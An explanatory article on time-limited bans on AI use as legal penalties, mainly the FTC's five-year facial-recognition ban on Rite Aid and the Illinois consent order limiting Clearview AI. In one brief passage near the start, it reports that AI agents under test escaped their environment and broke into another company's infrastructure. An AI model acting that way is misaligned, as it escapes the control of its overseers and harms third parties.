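# Time-limited bans on using AI as a penalty for misbehaviour

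## What is a time-limited ban on using AI?

In March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The FTC alleged that the chain's system had falsely flagged customers as known shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched and publicly accused people because of those alerts.

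A time-limited ban is an order that forbids a firm to use or supply an AI capability until a fixed date. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as matching faces or finding software flaws, not the whole product. The firm stays in business and keeps its other software. Rite Aid, for example, could still run ordinary security cameras, as long as it did not feed their images into a face-matching system.

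"Misbehaving AI" can mean that a firm uses a system carelessly or that a system acts in ways its maker did not intend. Rite Aid's case concerned careless use; as Lawfare notes, the alleged wrong was the unfair use of the technology. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), recounts a case of unintended behaviour from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. The precedents for time-limited bans mostly concern careless firms, so they are less informative about systems that act on their own. A firm may change its conduct because it fears a penalty, but an order can stop a runaway system only if people are able to switch it off.

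### Four choices in every order

Whoever drafts a ban must decide whom it binds, which capability or use it covers, where it applies and what ends it. These choices largely determine how much the ban costs the firm and how easily the firm can get around it. The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* specifies all four.

If an order named only one company, that company could move the banned activity to a subsidiary or hire a contractor to do it. The Rite Aid order therefore binds the parent company, its subsidiaries and its successors, and extends to any business they control. It also forbids them to help anyone else use the technology, or to use it "through an intermediary". It does not bind Rite Aid's suppliers, who can still sell the same technology to other shops.

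The capability is harder to define, because a ban on one named product would let the firm buy a rival one, while a ban on "AI" would also cover stock control and spam filters. The FTC defined the banned capability by its input, output and purpose, as a system that analyses faces to produce an output, such as a match or an alert, for security or surveillance. The definition excludes face scans that employees agree to for their work and systems that clinicians use only to provide medical care. The ban doesn't cover voice matching either, though other parts of the order put conditions on it.

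A ban can apply to a type of site, a group of customers or a territory. Rite Aid's ban covers retail stores, pharmacies and online retail platforms. The other well-known five-year ban, on the face-search company Clearview AI, covers only the US state of Illinois.

A ban can end on a fixed date or when the firm meets a condition. If the date is fixed, the firm gets the capability back whether or not it has improved. Meeting a condition might take a week or never happen, and somebody has to judge whether the firm has met it. The Rite Aid order combines the two. After the five years, the chain may use facial recognition only if it first sets up a monitoring programme, with a written assessment of the risks to consumers and tests under realistic conditions. It must also have scientific evidence that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate. Few lawmakers have set out the terms for ending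 a ban in this much detail. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven, none of which fully explained when operation may resume.

### How a ban differs from other measures

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, has separate categories for limits on use, legal mandates and financial remedies. A time-limited ban belongs to the first two because it is a limit on use that an authority imposes by law. The table compares it with the measures that people most easily confuse it with.

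| Measure | What it takes from the firm | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited ban | The use or supply of a capability | A fixed date |
| Suspension until fixed | A running service | The firm meets stated conditions |
| Permanent ban | A capability or a line of business | Nothing, unless the authority changes the order |
| Fine | Money | Payment |
| Product recall | A faulty product or feature already in use | Repair or withdrawal |
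| Model deletion | A trained model, often with its data | Destruction of the model |

A fine alone leaves the offender able to keep using the AI. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police for using Clearview AI's system without proper authorisation, a case that *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) includes in its survey of responses to AI harms. Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC imposed a ban but no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. The choice of a ban may therefore reflect the powers the FTC had left as well as its view of the best remedy.

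Courts and agencies often impose several measures together. In one case summarised by the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026), a court permanently barred the defendants from selling timeshare exit services and ordered them to pay $95 million in redress and a $45 million penalty. A ban with no end date can still turn out to be short. In 2024, the FTC barred the writing-assistant company Rytr from offering any AI service that generates consumer reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. According to Mondaq, the agency concluded that the complaint was legally insufficient and that the order burdened AI innovation.

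A recall fixes a defect, and the maker can keep selling the repaired product. When Tesla recalled about 50,000 vehicles, it removed a driving mode named "Assertive" and left the rest of the driving software in place. *What Comes After Harm?* warns that such narrow fixes don't address underlying design flaws and gaps in oversight, so similar harms may recur elsewhere.

Model deletion, which lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement, destroys a particular model. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, traces it to the FTC's 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. A firm that is only ordered to delete a model can still buy a similar one the next day, while a ban alone does not require the firm to destroy anything. The Rite Aid order includes both a ban and deletion.

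A suspension that lasts until a problem is fixed can end within weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its models after a US government directive. It restored them fully on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to.

### What a ban is for

A ban can serve four purposes, and they do not all call for the same order.

One purpose of a time-limited ban is deterrence, which means making the punished firm and others afraid to misbehave. Fines have the same aim. When Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaching an earlier privacy order, the FTC described the sum as a message to all companies. The argument for adding something to fines is that a rich firm can treat them as a cost of doing business. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, from FTC settlements to tobacco litigation,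 and concluded that money alone is unlikely to prevent future harm where companies can easily absorb the payments. It recommends combining money with orders about conduct. This supports conduct orders in general, but a time-limited ban is only one of many kinds.

Incapacitation does not depend on fear, because the order removes the means of doing harm for as long as it lasts. It needs somebody with the authority to stop the system and somebody with the technical ability to do it. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise it. For physical harms and for agentic systems, which take actions on their own, it was mostly the technical means. These proportions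 are rough because language models did the coding. If the pattern holds, a new legal power to ban would help more in cases like Rite Aid's than with escaped agents.

A ban can also give the firm time to fix problems by testing the system, retraining staff or deciding to stop using the system altogether. An end date alone does not require the firm to do any of this, so the conditions that apply after Rite Aid's five-year ban matter.

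The last purpose is to take away gains. Discussing model deletion, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, said that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm they build on it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). A ban serves this purpose only in part, because it cuts off future earnings from the capability but lets the firm keep what it has already made.

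A ban would be drafted differently for each of these aims. A regulator who mainly wants the system repaired has little reason to set an end date, because it makes sense to lift the ban once the system works. A date, or at least a minimum term, is more useful for deterrence, since a firm that can end its ban with a quick patch has less to fear. For incapacitation, the order needs to define the capability broadly and last as long as the danger, though nobody may be able to estimate how long that is when the order is issued.

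### How a US consent order binds a firm

The bans on Rite Aid and Clearview AI both came from consent orders. A consent order is a settlement that a court or agency issues as a binding order, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. Under the FTC's procedure (FTC, 2025), the commissioners may issue a complaint if, after an investigation, they have "reason to believe" that a firm has broken the law. A firm that settles signs an agreement in which it accepts a final order and gives up its right to judicial review, without admitting liability. The commissioners publish the proposed settlement for comment, normally for 30 days, and then decide whether to make it final.

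A recent case shows how long an FTC settlement can take to become final. Cox Media Group had sold small businesses an advertising service that supposedly used AI to listen to consumers' conversations, which it could not do. The FTC published the proposed settlement in May 2026, received two comments, and made the order final on 26 August by a vote of 2–0, according to *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (Rijo, 2026).

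Rite Aid's ban was imposed less directly, because the chain was already under a 2010 FTC order on data security. The agency sued in federal court in December 2023. On 26 February 2024 a judge entered an agreed court order in which Rite Aid consented to having the 2010 order rewritten. The commissioners issued the new version on 5 March, according to their modifying decision in the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The ban is in that administrative order rather than the court order, which affects what happens if Rite Aid breaks the ban.

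FTC orders commonly last 20 years, but individual provisions can end sooner. Rite Aid's order lasts 20 years and its ban lasts five, until about March 2029. If the FTC goes to court over an alleged breach, the order's 20-year term can restart from the date of that complaint. Shorter provisions don't restart, so a firm that broke the ban would be supervised for longer, but the ban would not be extended automatically.

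Anyone who breaches an administrative order faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, which the FTC must ask a federal district court to impose. The FTC (2025) raised the maximum from $51,744 in January 2025, and the government's online text of the rule, the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), still listed the new figure in July 2026. Agencies normally adjust such amounts for inflation every year, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had left it without the necessary price data, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

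The total penalty a firm could face, at up to $53,088 per violation, depends on how a court counts violations. Under the statute that the Supreme Court considered in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co* (1975), each violation is a separate offence, and when a firm continuously fails to obey, each day counts as one. If a court counted by the day, a firm that ran a forbidden system for the whole of a five-year ban would face a penalty of at most about $97 million. Counting by store or by customer would make the maximum far higher. Judges can set penalties well below the maximum. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*, a district court counted 17,940,521 violations of a consent order, one for each letter in a mass mailing, and set a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter.

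Breaching a court order is contempt of court. The FTC can ask a federal judge for a permanent injunction "in proper cases", and a firm that disobeys one answers to that judge. The FTC (2026) announced that in May 2026 a court in Nevada held the payment processor Cliq and two of its executives in civil contempt for violating an order they had agreed to in 2015. Cliq had unlawfully processed hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions, and the court set the sanction at $6.5 million to compensate for the harm.

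## What did the FTC forbid Rite Aid to do?

Rite Aid was already under an FTC order when it started scanning its customers' faces. A few years earlier, news outlets had found legible pharmacy labels and job applications in open dumpsters that its pharmacies used in at least seven cities. The chain settled with the FTC in November 2010 and accepted a 20-year order on data security. The order required it to run a written security programme, carefully choose contractors who handled customers' data, hire an outside assessor every two years and keep records. When the FTC (2023) sued Rite Aid over facial recognition, it also accused the company of breaking the 2010 order.

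### The watchlist and its alerts

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from at least 2012 until 2020, most of them in and around large cities. Two outside vendors supplied and ran the software, and worked with Rite Aid to build a watchlist of people whom the company believed had stolen or tried to steal from a shop, or whom the police were looking for. Each entry held a photograph and, if known, the person's name, year of birth and supposed offence. Most of the photographs came from security cameras and employees' phones, and some showed a driving licence or a picture on a screen. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to them or to the media.

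Rite Aid set up cameras to photograph every customer who walked in. The software compared each face with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their work phones with the two pictures side by side and an instruction. For most people on the list, employees were told to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that barely passed the threshold.

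### False matches

Nobody knows how often the system was wrong, because Rite Aid did not keep count. The second vendor's software let staff mark an alert as a bad match, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. They still logged thousands of false matches in those months.

The FTC also found signs of error in where the alerts occurred. One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another, which set off more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same person in a faraway city that one person could hardly have caused both. This is stronger evidence of error than distance alone, because a shoplifter could have travelled between cities.

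Employees acting on these alerts stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another shop, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a photograph that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

When it announced the case, the FTC said that false positives were more likely in shops in plurality-Black and Asian communities, meaning areas where one of those groups is the largest. The evidence in its complaint is indirect, because the agency had no measured error rates to compare. It found that alerts in those areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. Alerts for people with typically feminine names showed the same pattern. This makes a gap in accuracy likely but doesn't show how large it was. The figures on exposure are firmer. About 80 per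 cent of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

### The two charges

The FTC's first charge was that Rite Aid had used facial recognition unfairly; it did not argue that using the technology in shops is unlawful in itself. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. According to the FTC, Rite Aid was at fault because it did almost nothing to prevent foreseeable mistakes. It never asked its first vendor for accuracy tests, although the vendor's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy. Staff were supposed to check a match by calling out the person's name, but by July 2020 most entries on the watchlist had no full name. An internal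 presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

The second charge was that Rite Aid had broken the 2010 order. Since 2017 it had passed personal information to more than 420 contractors. It had vetted many of them by telephone without keeping documents, and had signed many contracts with few or no security terms. One outside assessor warned the company by January 2020 that it was failing to recheck contractors, and another reported the same problem and several others by January 2022. But the 2010 order required Rite Aid to send the FTC only the first assessment, so it kept the later ones on file and provided them if the agency asked. According to the FTC, the company broke the order for about six years before the agency sued.

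The FTC's complaint over this breach asked for an injunction and whatever other relief the court thought proper, but not civil penalties. The FTC did not explain why it left them out, though Rite Aid's bankruptcy may have been a reason.

Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops. The FTC said that a much larger rollout followed a small pilot. Because they settled, no court decided which account was right.

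### The clauses of the order

The five-year ban covers only facial recognition. The order places facial recognition in a wider class, automated biometric security or surveillance systems. According to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*, this class includes any machine-based system that analyses or uses consumers' biometric information for security or surveillance. The order requires a monitoring programme for the whole class, and Rite Aid must have one in place before it can return to facial recognition. This requirement lasts as long as the order, until at least March 2044.

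The deletion clause required Rite Aid to destroy the photographs and videos it had collected for facial recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance* says the company had 45 days to delete its own copies, and 60 days to identify everyone else who had received the images and instruct them to delete theirs. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024), a law firm's commentary, adds that recipients must confirm the deletion in writing, but that the instruction goes only to non-governmental recipients. Police could therefore keep any pictures that Rite Aid had given them. The clause also did not cover the vendors' general matching software, unless it was derived from Rite Aid's images.

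The order also replaces the 2010 security programme with a stricter one. Rite Aid must again hire an outside assessor, and it must report certain data breaches to the FTC within 72 hours. Its chief executive must also certify to the FTC each year that the company is complying with the order, which the 2010 order did not require. A named person therefore vouches for the company's compliance, though the information still comes from the company.

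### Conditions for any later system

The monitoring programme's requirements correspond almost point by point to the failures alleged in the complaint. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the programme in detail, and the table lists the main requirements beside the FTC's allegations.

| What the FTC alleged | What Rite Aid must do with any later system |
|---|---|
| It asked neither vendor for evidence of accuracy and did not measure false alerts during the pilot | Test the system before use and at least once a year, in conditions close to those in its shops |
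| It never checked whether errors varied by race or gender | Test for differences by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age and disability, separately and in combination |
| Staff added blurry and badly lit photographs, against company policy | Write and enforce standards for image quality |
| It planned one to two hours of training, rarely checked that staff had received it, and barely mentioned false matches | Train operators every year on how to interpret results and on the system's known limits |
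| Staff left most alerts without a recorded outcome | Document wrong results and what staff did because of them |
| It kept the system secret from customers | Put up notices, and write to people it adds to the database or acts against |

Customers can also complain, and Rite Aid must acknowledge each complaint within seven days and give a substantive answer within 30. Under the old system, a shopper wrongly accused by staff might never have learned that software had flagged them.

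The programme also requires Rite Aid to shut down a system if it has reason to believe that the system's inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm to consumers, the FTC explained. Baker Botts adds that the duty extends to any system without competent and reliable scientific evidence that it is accurate. In effect, Rite Aid must itself suspend a system until the problem is fixed. How strict this duty is depends on interpretation, because every face-matching system makes some mistakes. A literal reading would rule out all of them, while a generous one would let Rite Aid keep using a system as long as it could point to some safeguards.

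Rite Aid would make that judgment first. The order requires an outside assessor for information security but not for the biometric monitoring programme, as Perkins Coie noted. Rite Aid, which had failed to test its earlier system for years, would therefore have been responsible for testing the next one. The FTC kept the right to monitor compliance, but it would have had to request the records and review them itself.

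### Bedoya's statement and the critics

The commissioners approved the case 3–0, and one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, published a separate statement. DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) reports that he called the programme "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". He argued that the FTC Act requires any company that automates important decisions about people's lives to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whether or not it uses facial recognition. He also warned companies to expect outside assessors in future orders, which suggests he saw their absence from this one as a gap.

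In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, Bedoya (2024) said that the FTC would not hesitate to ban companies from using unfair algorithms that substantially injure people, and that conduct like Rite Aid's "may be pervasive". His examples were software that screens job applicants, advertising systems that steer housing adverts by race or sex, and lenders' pricing models. He argued that people cannot avoid this kind of harm because it is invisible to them. This matters legally because the Act does not treat harm as unfair if consumers could reasonably avoid it. These were his own views and did not bind the other commissioners.

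The privacy group EPIC welcomed the action in *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, but said that facial recognition surveillance "can be harmful in any context". Anyone who agrees has reason to object to the ban's end date. The order treats Rite Aid's errors as a management failure that better testing and training could fix, and it lets the chain try facial recognition again after five years. A better-run system would accuse fewer innocent people but would still scan every customer's face.

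Another weakness is that the software's vendors remained free to sell the same product on the same terms. Two companies had supplied the software while disclaiming its accuracy, and the FTC neither sued them nor named them in its complaint. The law firm Perkins Coie concluded from the case that a company that buys an AI tool is responsible for checking it, which is a useful warning to retailers.

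### A ban on a system already switched off

Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition more than three years before it agreed to the ban. The company stressed this, and said it had stopped before the FTC began investigating that use. The FTC did not dispute that the use had ended, but alleged that Rite Aid stopped "only after" learning that press coverage was about to appear. Reuters published its investigation of the chain's cameras in 2020 (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*, 2023).

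So the ban did not end the false accusations. The FTC argued for one because Rite Aid still ran pharmacies and had "the means, ability, and incentive" to start scanning faces again. That is a reasonable ground for a preventive order, but because Rite Aid had already stopped, we can't compare its behaviour before and after the ban to see what effect it had. If Rite Aid scanned no faces in 2024, the ban may have been the reason, or the company may not have wanted to return to a system that had already embarrassed it. The case is therefore weak evidence on deterrence.

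Rite Aid also gave up little by accepting the ban, because it was bankrupt and had already stopped using facial recognition. It had filed for bankruptcy on 15 October 2023, two months before the settlement, and the bankruptcy court had to approve the deal. The facial recognition case had not caused the filing, which Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy* attributes to debt, weak sales and hundreds of lawsuits over the chain's role in the opioid crisis. Rite Aid said it was pleased to "put this matter behind us". A profitable retailer that relied on facial recognition every day might have fought the same order in court.

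### After the shops closed

Rite Aid came out of its first bankruptcy smaller and filed again in May 2025, with about 1,245 shops left of the 2,284 it had in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rite Aid files for bankruptcy again* (2025) reported that the company planned to close or sell all of them. The last 89 closed at the start of October (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). Its lawyers at Paul, Weiss (2026) reported that what remained of the company left bankruptcy on 31 December 2025, after selling substantially all its assets.

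The ban therefore applied to working shops for about 19 of its 60 months. It formally continues until March 2029, but Rite Aid no longer has any shops where it could apply. The monitoring programme will also go untested for facial recognition, because Rite Aid would have needed it for that purpose only after the ban ended.

The company's collapse mattered less for the deletion clause. If the 45 days ran from the date of the order, Rite Aid had to destroy its images by late April 2024, a year before its second bankruptcy. If it complied, there was no watchlist of suspected shoplifters left for a buyer to acquire when the company sold its assets.

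The rival chain CVS now runs 63 former Rite Aid shops in Idaho, Oregon and Washington, and it took over the prescription files of 626 pharmacies, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The FTC's order binds Rite Aid's successors, but under US law a company that buys assets does not usually take on the seller's legal obligations. Neither the FTC nor a court appears to have ruled on whether the order applies to CVS. CVS is therefore probably free to install facial recognition in shops where Rite Aid could not have used it until 2029. For a ban to survive a sale, a regulator would have to attach it to the premises or the customer data, or make the sale conditional on the buyer accepting it.

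## What did the Illinois order forbid Clearview AI to do?

Unlike the FTC's order, which bound a user of facial recognition, the Illinois order binds a supplier, Clearview AI, which is based in New York. In a federal appeal ruling, *In re Clearview AI*, Judge Hamilton (2026) described its service as "a search engine for faces". Clearview copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and its software turns each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers that describes the face's geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back the other photographs of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion. By May 2022 the database held 20 billion images, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams (2022) quoted.

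Clearview at first served private customers as well as the police. According to Courthouse News, the lawsuit that led to the order alleged that Clearview had sold access to the Chicago Cubs baseball team and to the actor and investor Ashton Kutcher, and that it had worked extensively with Illinois police since 2019.

### A private lawsuit under a state law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) regulates what private companies do with fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans. Before collecting this data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it. The Act counts a scan of face geometry as biometric data, but not an ordinary photograph, so the case against Clearview depended on what it did with the photographs after copying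 them.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois branch and four other groups sued Clearview on 28 May 2020 in the Circuit Court of Cook County, a state court in Chicago. Some of the groups work with survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants or sex workers, who can be in danger if a stranger identifies them from a snapshot. No regulator took part. BIPA lets people sue over violations themselves. They can ask for an injunction and at least $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. The plaintiffs asked for an injunction and their legal fees, but no damages.

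Clearview asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had ended all its conduct in Illinois, that BIPA covers neither photographs nor conduct outside the state, and that the First Amendment protected its work, according to the case summary in DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*. Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson denied the request in August 2021. She rejected the free speech argument, saying that BIPA's restrictions were "no greater than what is essential" to protect residents' privacy and security, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022).

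That ruling only let the case proceed. The two sides settled in May 2022, and on 11 May the judge turned the main terms into a consent order. Clearview admitted nothing, and the court made no final ruling on whether it had broken the law.

### Who may still search the database

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* restricts access, paid or free, to Clearview's database of facial vectors. It combines a permanent nationwide ban with five-year bans on access for customers in Illinois.

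Paragraph 2 bans Clearview from giving access to any private company or individual in the United States unless BIPA would allow it. Clearview could meet BIPA's consent rules, which is hardly practical with billions of faces, or rely on one of the Act's exemptions. The most important exemption here is for banks and other financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law. Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said the company did "not have plans" to serve anyone except government agencies, and it seems to have kept to that. In July 2026 Hamilton described its customers since the settlement as only federal and state agencies and their contractors.

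Under paragraph 3, this ban no longer applies if lawmakers amend BIPA or another law so that Clearview could otherwise serve private customers.

Paragraph 4 bars Clearview from giving state, county and local agencies in Illinois, including the police and the agencies' contractors in the state, access to its database for five years. Paragraph 5 bars access for private entities in Illinois for five years, even if BIPA would allow it. A bank in Chicago therefore cannot search the database until May 2027, while a bank in Milwaukee could do so today if Clearview chose to sell to it. Paragraph 6 lets Clearview serve everyone else, including federal agencies in Illinois.

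| Customer | Does the order allow access before 11 May 2027? | And afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois state or local agency, or its contractor in Illinois | No | Yes |
| Private company in Illinois | No | Only if BIPA allows it |
| Private company in another state | Only if BIPA allows it | Only if BIPA allows it |
| State or local agency outside Illinois | Yes | Yes |
| Federal agency, including its Illinois offices | Yes | Yes |

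The order covers the database but not the software. The New York Times pointed out that Clearview can still sell companies its matching algorithm without the 20 billion images. A definition based on what a system does, like the one in Rite Aid's ban, could have covered the algorithm too.

### Reaching the police through their supplier

BIPA does not apply to state and local agencies, so nobody could use it to sue the Chicago police for searching faces. But Clearview is a private company, so the plaintiffs could sue it over the face scans that make those searches possible. If a supplier can no longer give the police access to a tool, the police can't use it.

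BIPA also exempts contractors "when working for" a state agency or local government. Clearview filed a counterclaim based on that exemption, and a court might have agreed with it. The settlement did not decide whether the exemption applied. Clearview stated that its current business fell under it but agreed not to rely on it in Illinois for five years, as the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* explains. In return, the groups dropped their claims and promised not to sue again over the same practices as long as Clearview complied.

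The plaintiffs therefore obtained the police ban by bargaining, and it may go further than anything a judge could have ordered under BIPA after a trial. That could be why it expires, while the ban on private customers, where BIPA gave the plaintiffs a stronger case, does not. The exemption does not mention contractors for federal agencies, but the settlement did not restrict Clearview's federal business either.

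The order took one very large database away from Illinois police, but they could still use facial recognition because the order applied only to Clearview. In 2020 a Chicago police spokesman said that the department was still using another firm's facial recognition, according to the Daily Herald's *Chicago police drop Clearview facial recognition technology*. The Illinois State Police told Taxay (2026), in *Stalled surveillance bill highlights tension between privacy and public safety*, that it may use image matching in criminal investigations and against imminent threats. In Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*, Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that states need privacy laws like BIPA and that those laws must also ban government use.

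### Opt-outs, filters and trial accounts

Clearview's other duties are in its contract with the plaintiffs, which the ACLU published as *Settlement Agreement & Release*. The court can enforce both the contract and the order.

Clearview must keep an online form through which Illinois residents can opt out of its search results by submitting a photograph of their face. Clearview must then block results that show them and avoid collecting new pictures of them, "to the best of Clearview's ability". It may use the submitted photograph only for these purposes and for related litigation. It also had to spend $50,000 on internet advertisements for the form, which is less than half a cent per resident of the state.

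For five years, Clearview must also filter out photographs whose location data shows that they were taken or uploaded in Illinois. The ACLU said that Clearview would "continue" this filtering, so the company was already doing it. The filter misses photographs without location data, and photographs of Illinois residents taken elsewhere, such as on holiday in Florida. The form and the filter are weak, but they matter because they apply to searches by all of Clearview's customers, whereas the five-year bans do not stop a police officer in Texas from searching for someone who lives in Illinois.

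The settlement also required Clearview to delete the facial vectors it had made before it stopped serving private customers. But it allowed the company to make them again under the contractor exemption, and the plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview would do so or already had. The deletion therefore changed very little. Other lawsuits also delayed it by requiring Clearview to preserve the old vectors as evidence, though the company had to stop using them within 14 days of the order.

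According to the ACLU, Clearview also had to stop offering free trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge or approval. Clearview had used these trials to find customers. Police at the University of Illinois at Chicago, for example, used a free version in investigations and then bought the product, according to department emails that Macaraniag reported on in *'Don't stop at one search'*.

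Neither the settlement nor the order mentions trial accounts by name, but the order bans both free and paid access for government employees who are "not acting in their official capacity". This wording is looser than the ACLU's summary, because an officer in another state who tried the tool on a real case without telling a supervisor might claim to be acting officially. The rule is clearer in Illinois, where no individual employee of a state or local agency may have access during the five years, even at work.

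Clearview paid $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs, in four instalments. It paid no damages and no fine.

### What Clearview had already stopped doing

Clearview ended its two-year, $49,875 contract with the Chicago police on 1 May 2020, four weeks before the ACLU sued. When it settled in 2022, Clearview said that it had no police customers in Illinois. It said in its press release that the settlement did not change its current business with government agencies, and Ton-That told reporters that the company's position on private sales was also unchanged.

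The order therefore partly made legally binding what Clearview was already doing. This still had some value, because Clearview could have reversed a voluntary withdrawal at any time, whereas under the order it risked contempt of court if it returned to Illinois police departments within five years. But the order probably did Clearview little harm, and it can't explain a withdrawal that happened two years earlier. Clearview left Chicago a few months after the New York Times exposed its business in January 2020, and bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits may have had more effect than the order.

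### Searches from outside the state

There appears to be no public report that Clearview has broken the order. The ACLU's page on the case lists no court filing after May 2022, which suggests that the plaintiffs have not accused Clearview of a breach. This is weak evidence of compliance, because only the parties can enforce the order, and neither the order nor the settlement requires Clearview to report who its customers are or to allow an audit.

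Clearview has been less cooperative where an order threatened its business. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was still challenging a fine from the UK's data protection regulator, and that it argued an order to delete data could put it out of business. Its apparent compliance in Illinois may therefore reflect how little the order there required.

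Federal agents in Illinois can use the database that local police cannot. The Chicago Sun-Times article *ICE has powerful facial recognition app Illinois cops are barred from using* reported that the Trump administration has contracts with Clearview and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police, has the tool. Paragraph 6 of the order expressly allows this. It is a serious gap for undocumented immigrants, one of the groups the lawsuit was meant to protect.

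Local police might also get around the ban by asking a force in another state to run a search for them. The order forbids Clearview to give Illinois agencies access, but it places no duty on the agencies themselves. No public report seems to show an Illinois agency doing this, though police elsewhere have done it:

- Austin, Texas, bars its employees from using facial recognition. Its police made 13 requests for face matching to a neighbouring department, and some of these led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do it for them*. Police in the suburb of Leander, which has no such ban, have Clearview.
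- New York police, whose own policy strictly limits facial recognition, had a fire marshal run a Clearview search to identify a student protester, as Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* describes.

An Illinois detective would not have to go far. Police in Evansville, in the neighbouring state of Indiana, use Clearview, The Record reported.

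A bill in the Illinois legislature would have closed this gap by binding the police directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5521* (2026) would bar law enforcement agencies from using facial recognition, requesting it or obtaining it through another agency. The ACLU of Illinois' *HB 5521* (2026) adds that people could sue if an agency violated their rights under the Act. But the bill missed a committee deadline on 27 March 2026 and went back to the House Rules Committee. On the same day, police arrested a man suspected of killing a Chicago student, and the authorities said facial recognition had helped identify him. The bill's supporters told Taxay that they would not revive it that session.

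The ACLU's settlement may also have made a wider ban harder to win. In a separate class action, lawyers for people across the United States agreed to a deal that would have given class members the value of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview but placed no new limits on its business. Two class members objected, partly because the company could carry on as before. Hamilton found that the lawyers could reasonably settle without an injunction, partly because the ACLU's settlement had "blunted" their strongest claims for one. The appeal court still threw out the deal in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people who stood to receive the least.

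### When the five years end

The five-year bans end on 11 May 2027, as does Clearview's duty to filter out Illinois photographs. Unlike Rite Aid, Clearview does not have to pass a test or change its product first. The opt-out form and the nationwide ban on most private customers continue. Clearview could offer its database to the Chicago police again the next day without breaching the order, but neither Clearview nor the ACLU appears to have announced what it will do next.

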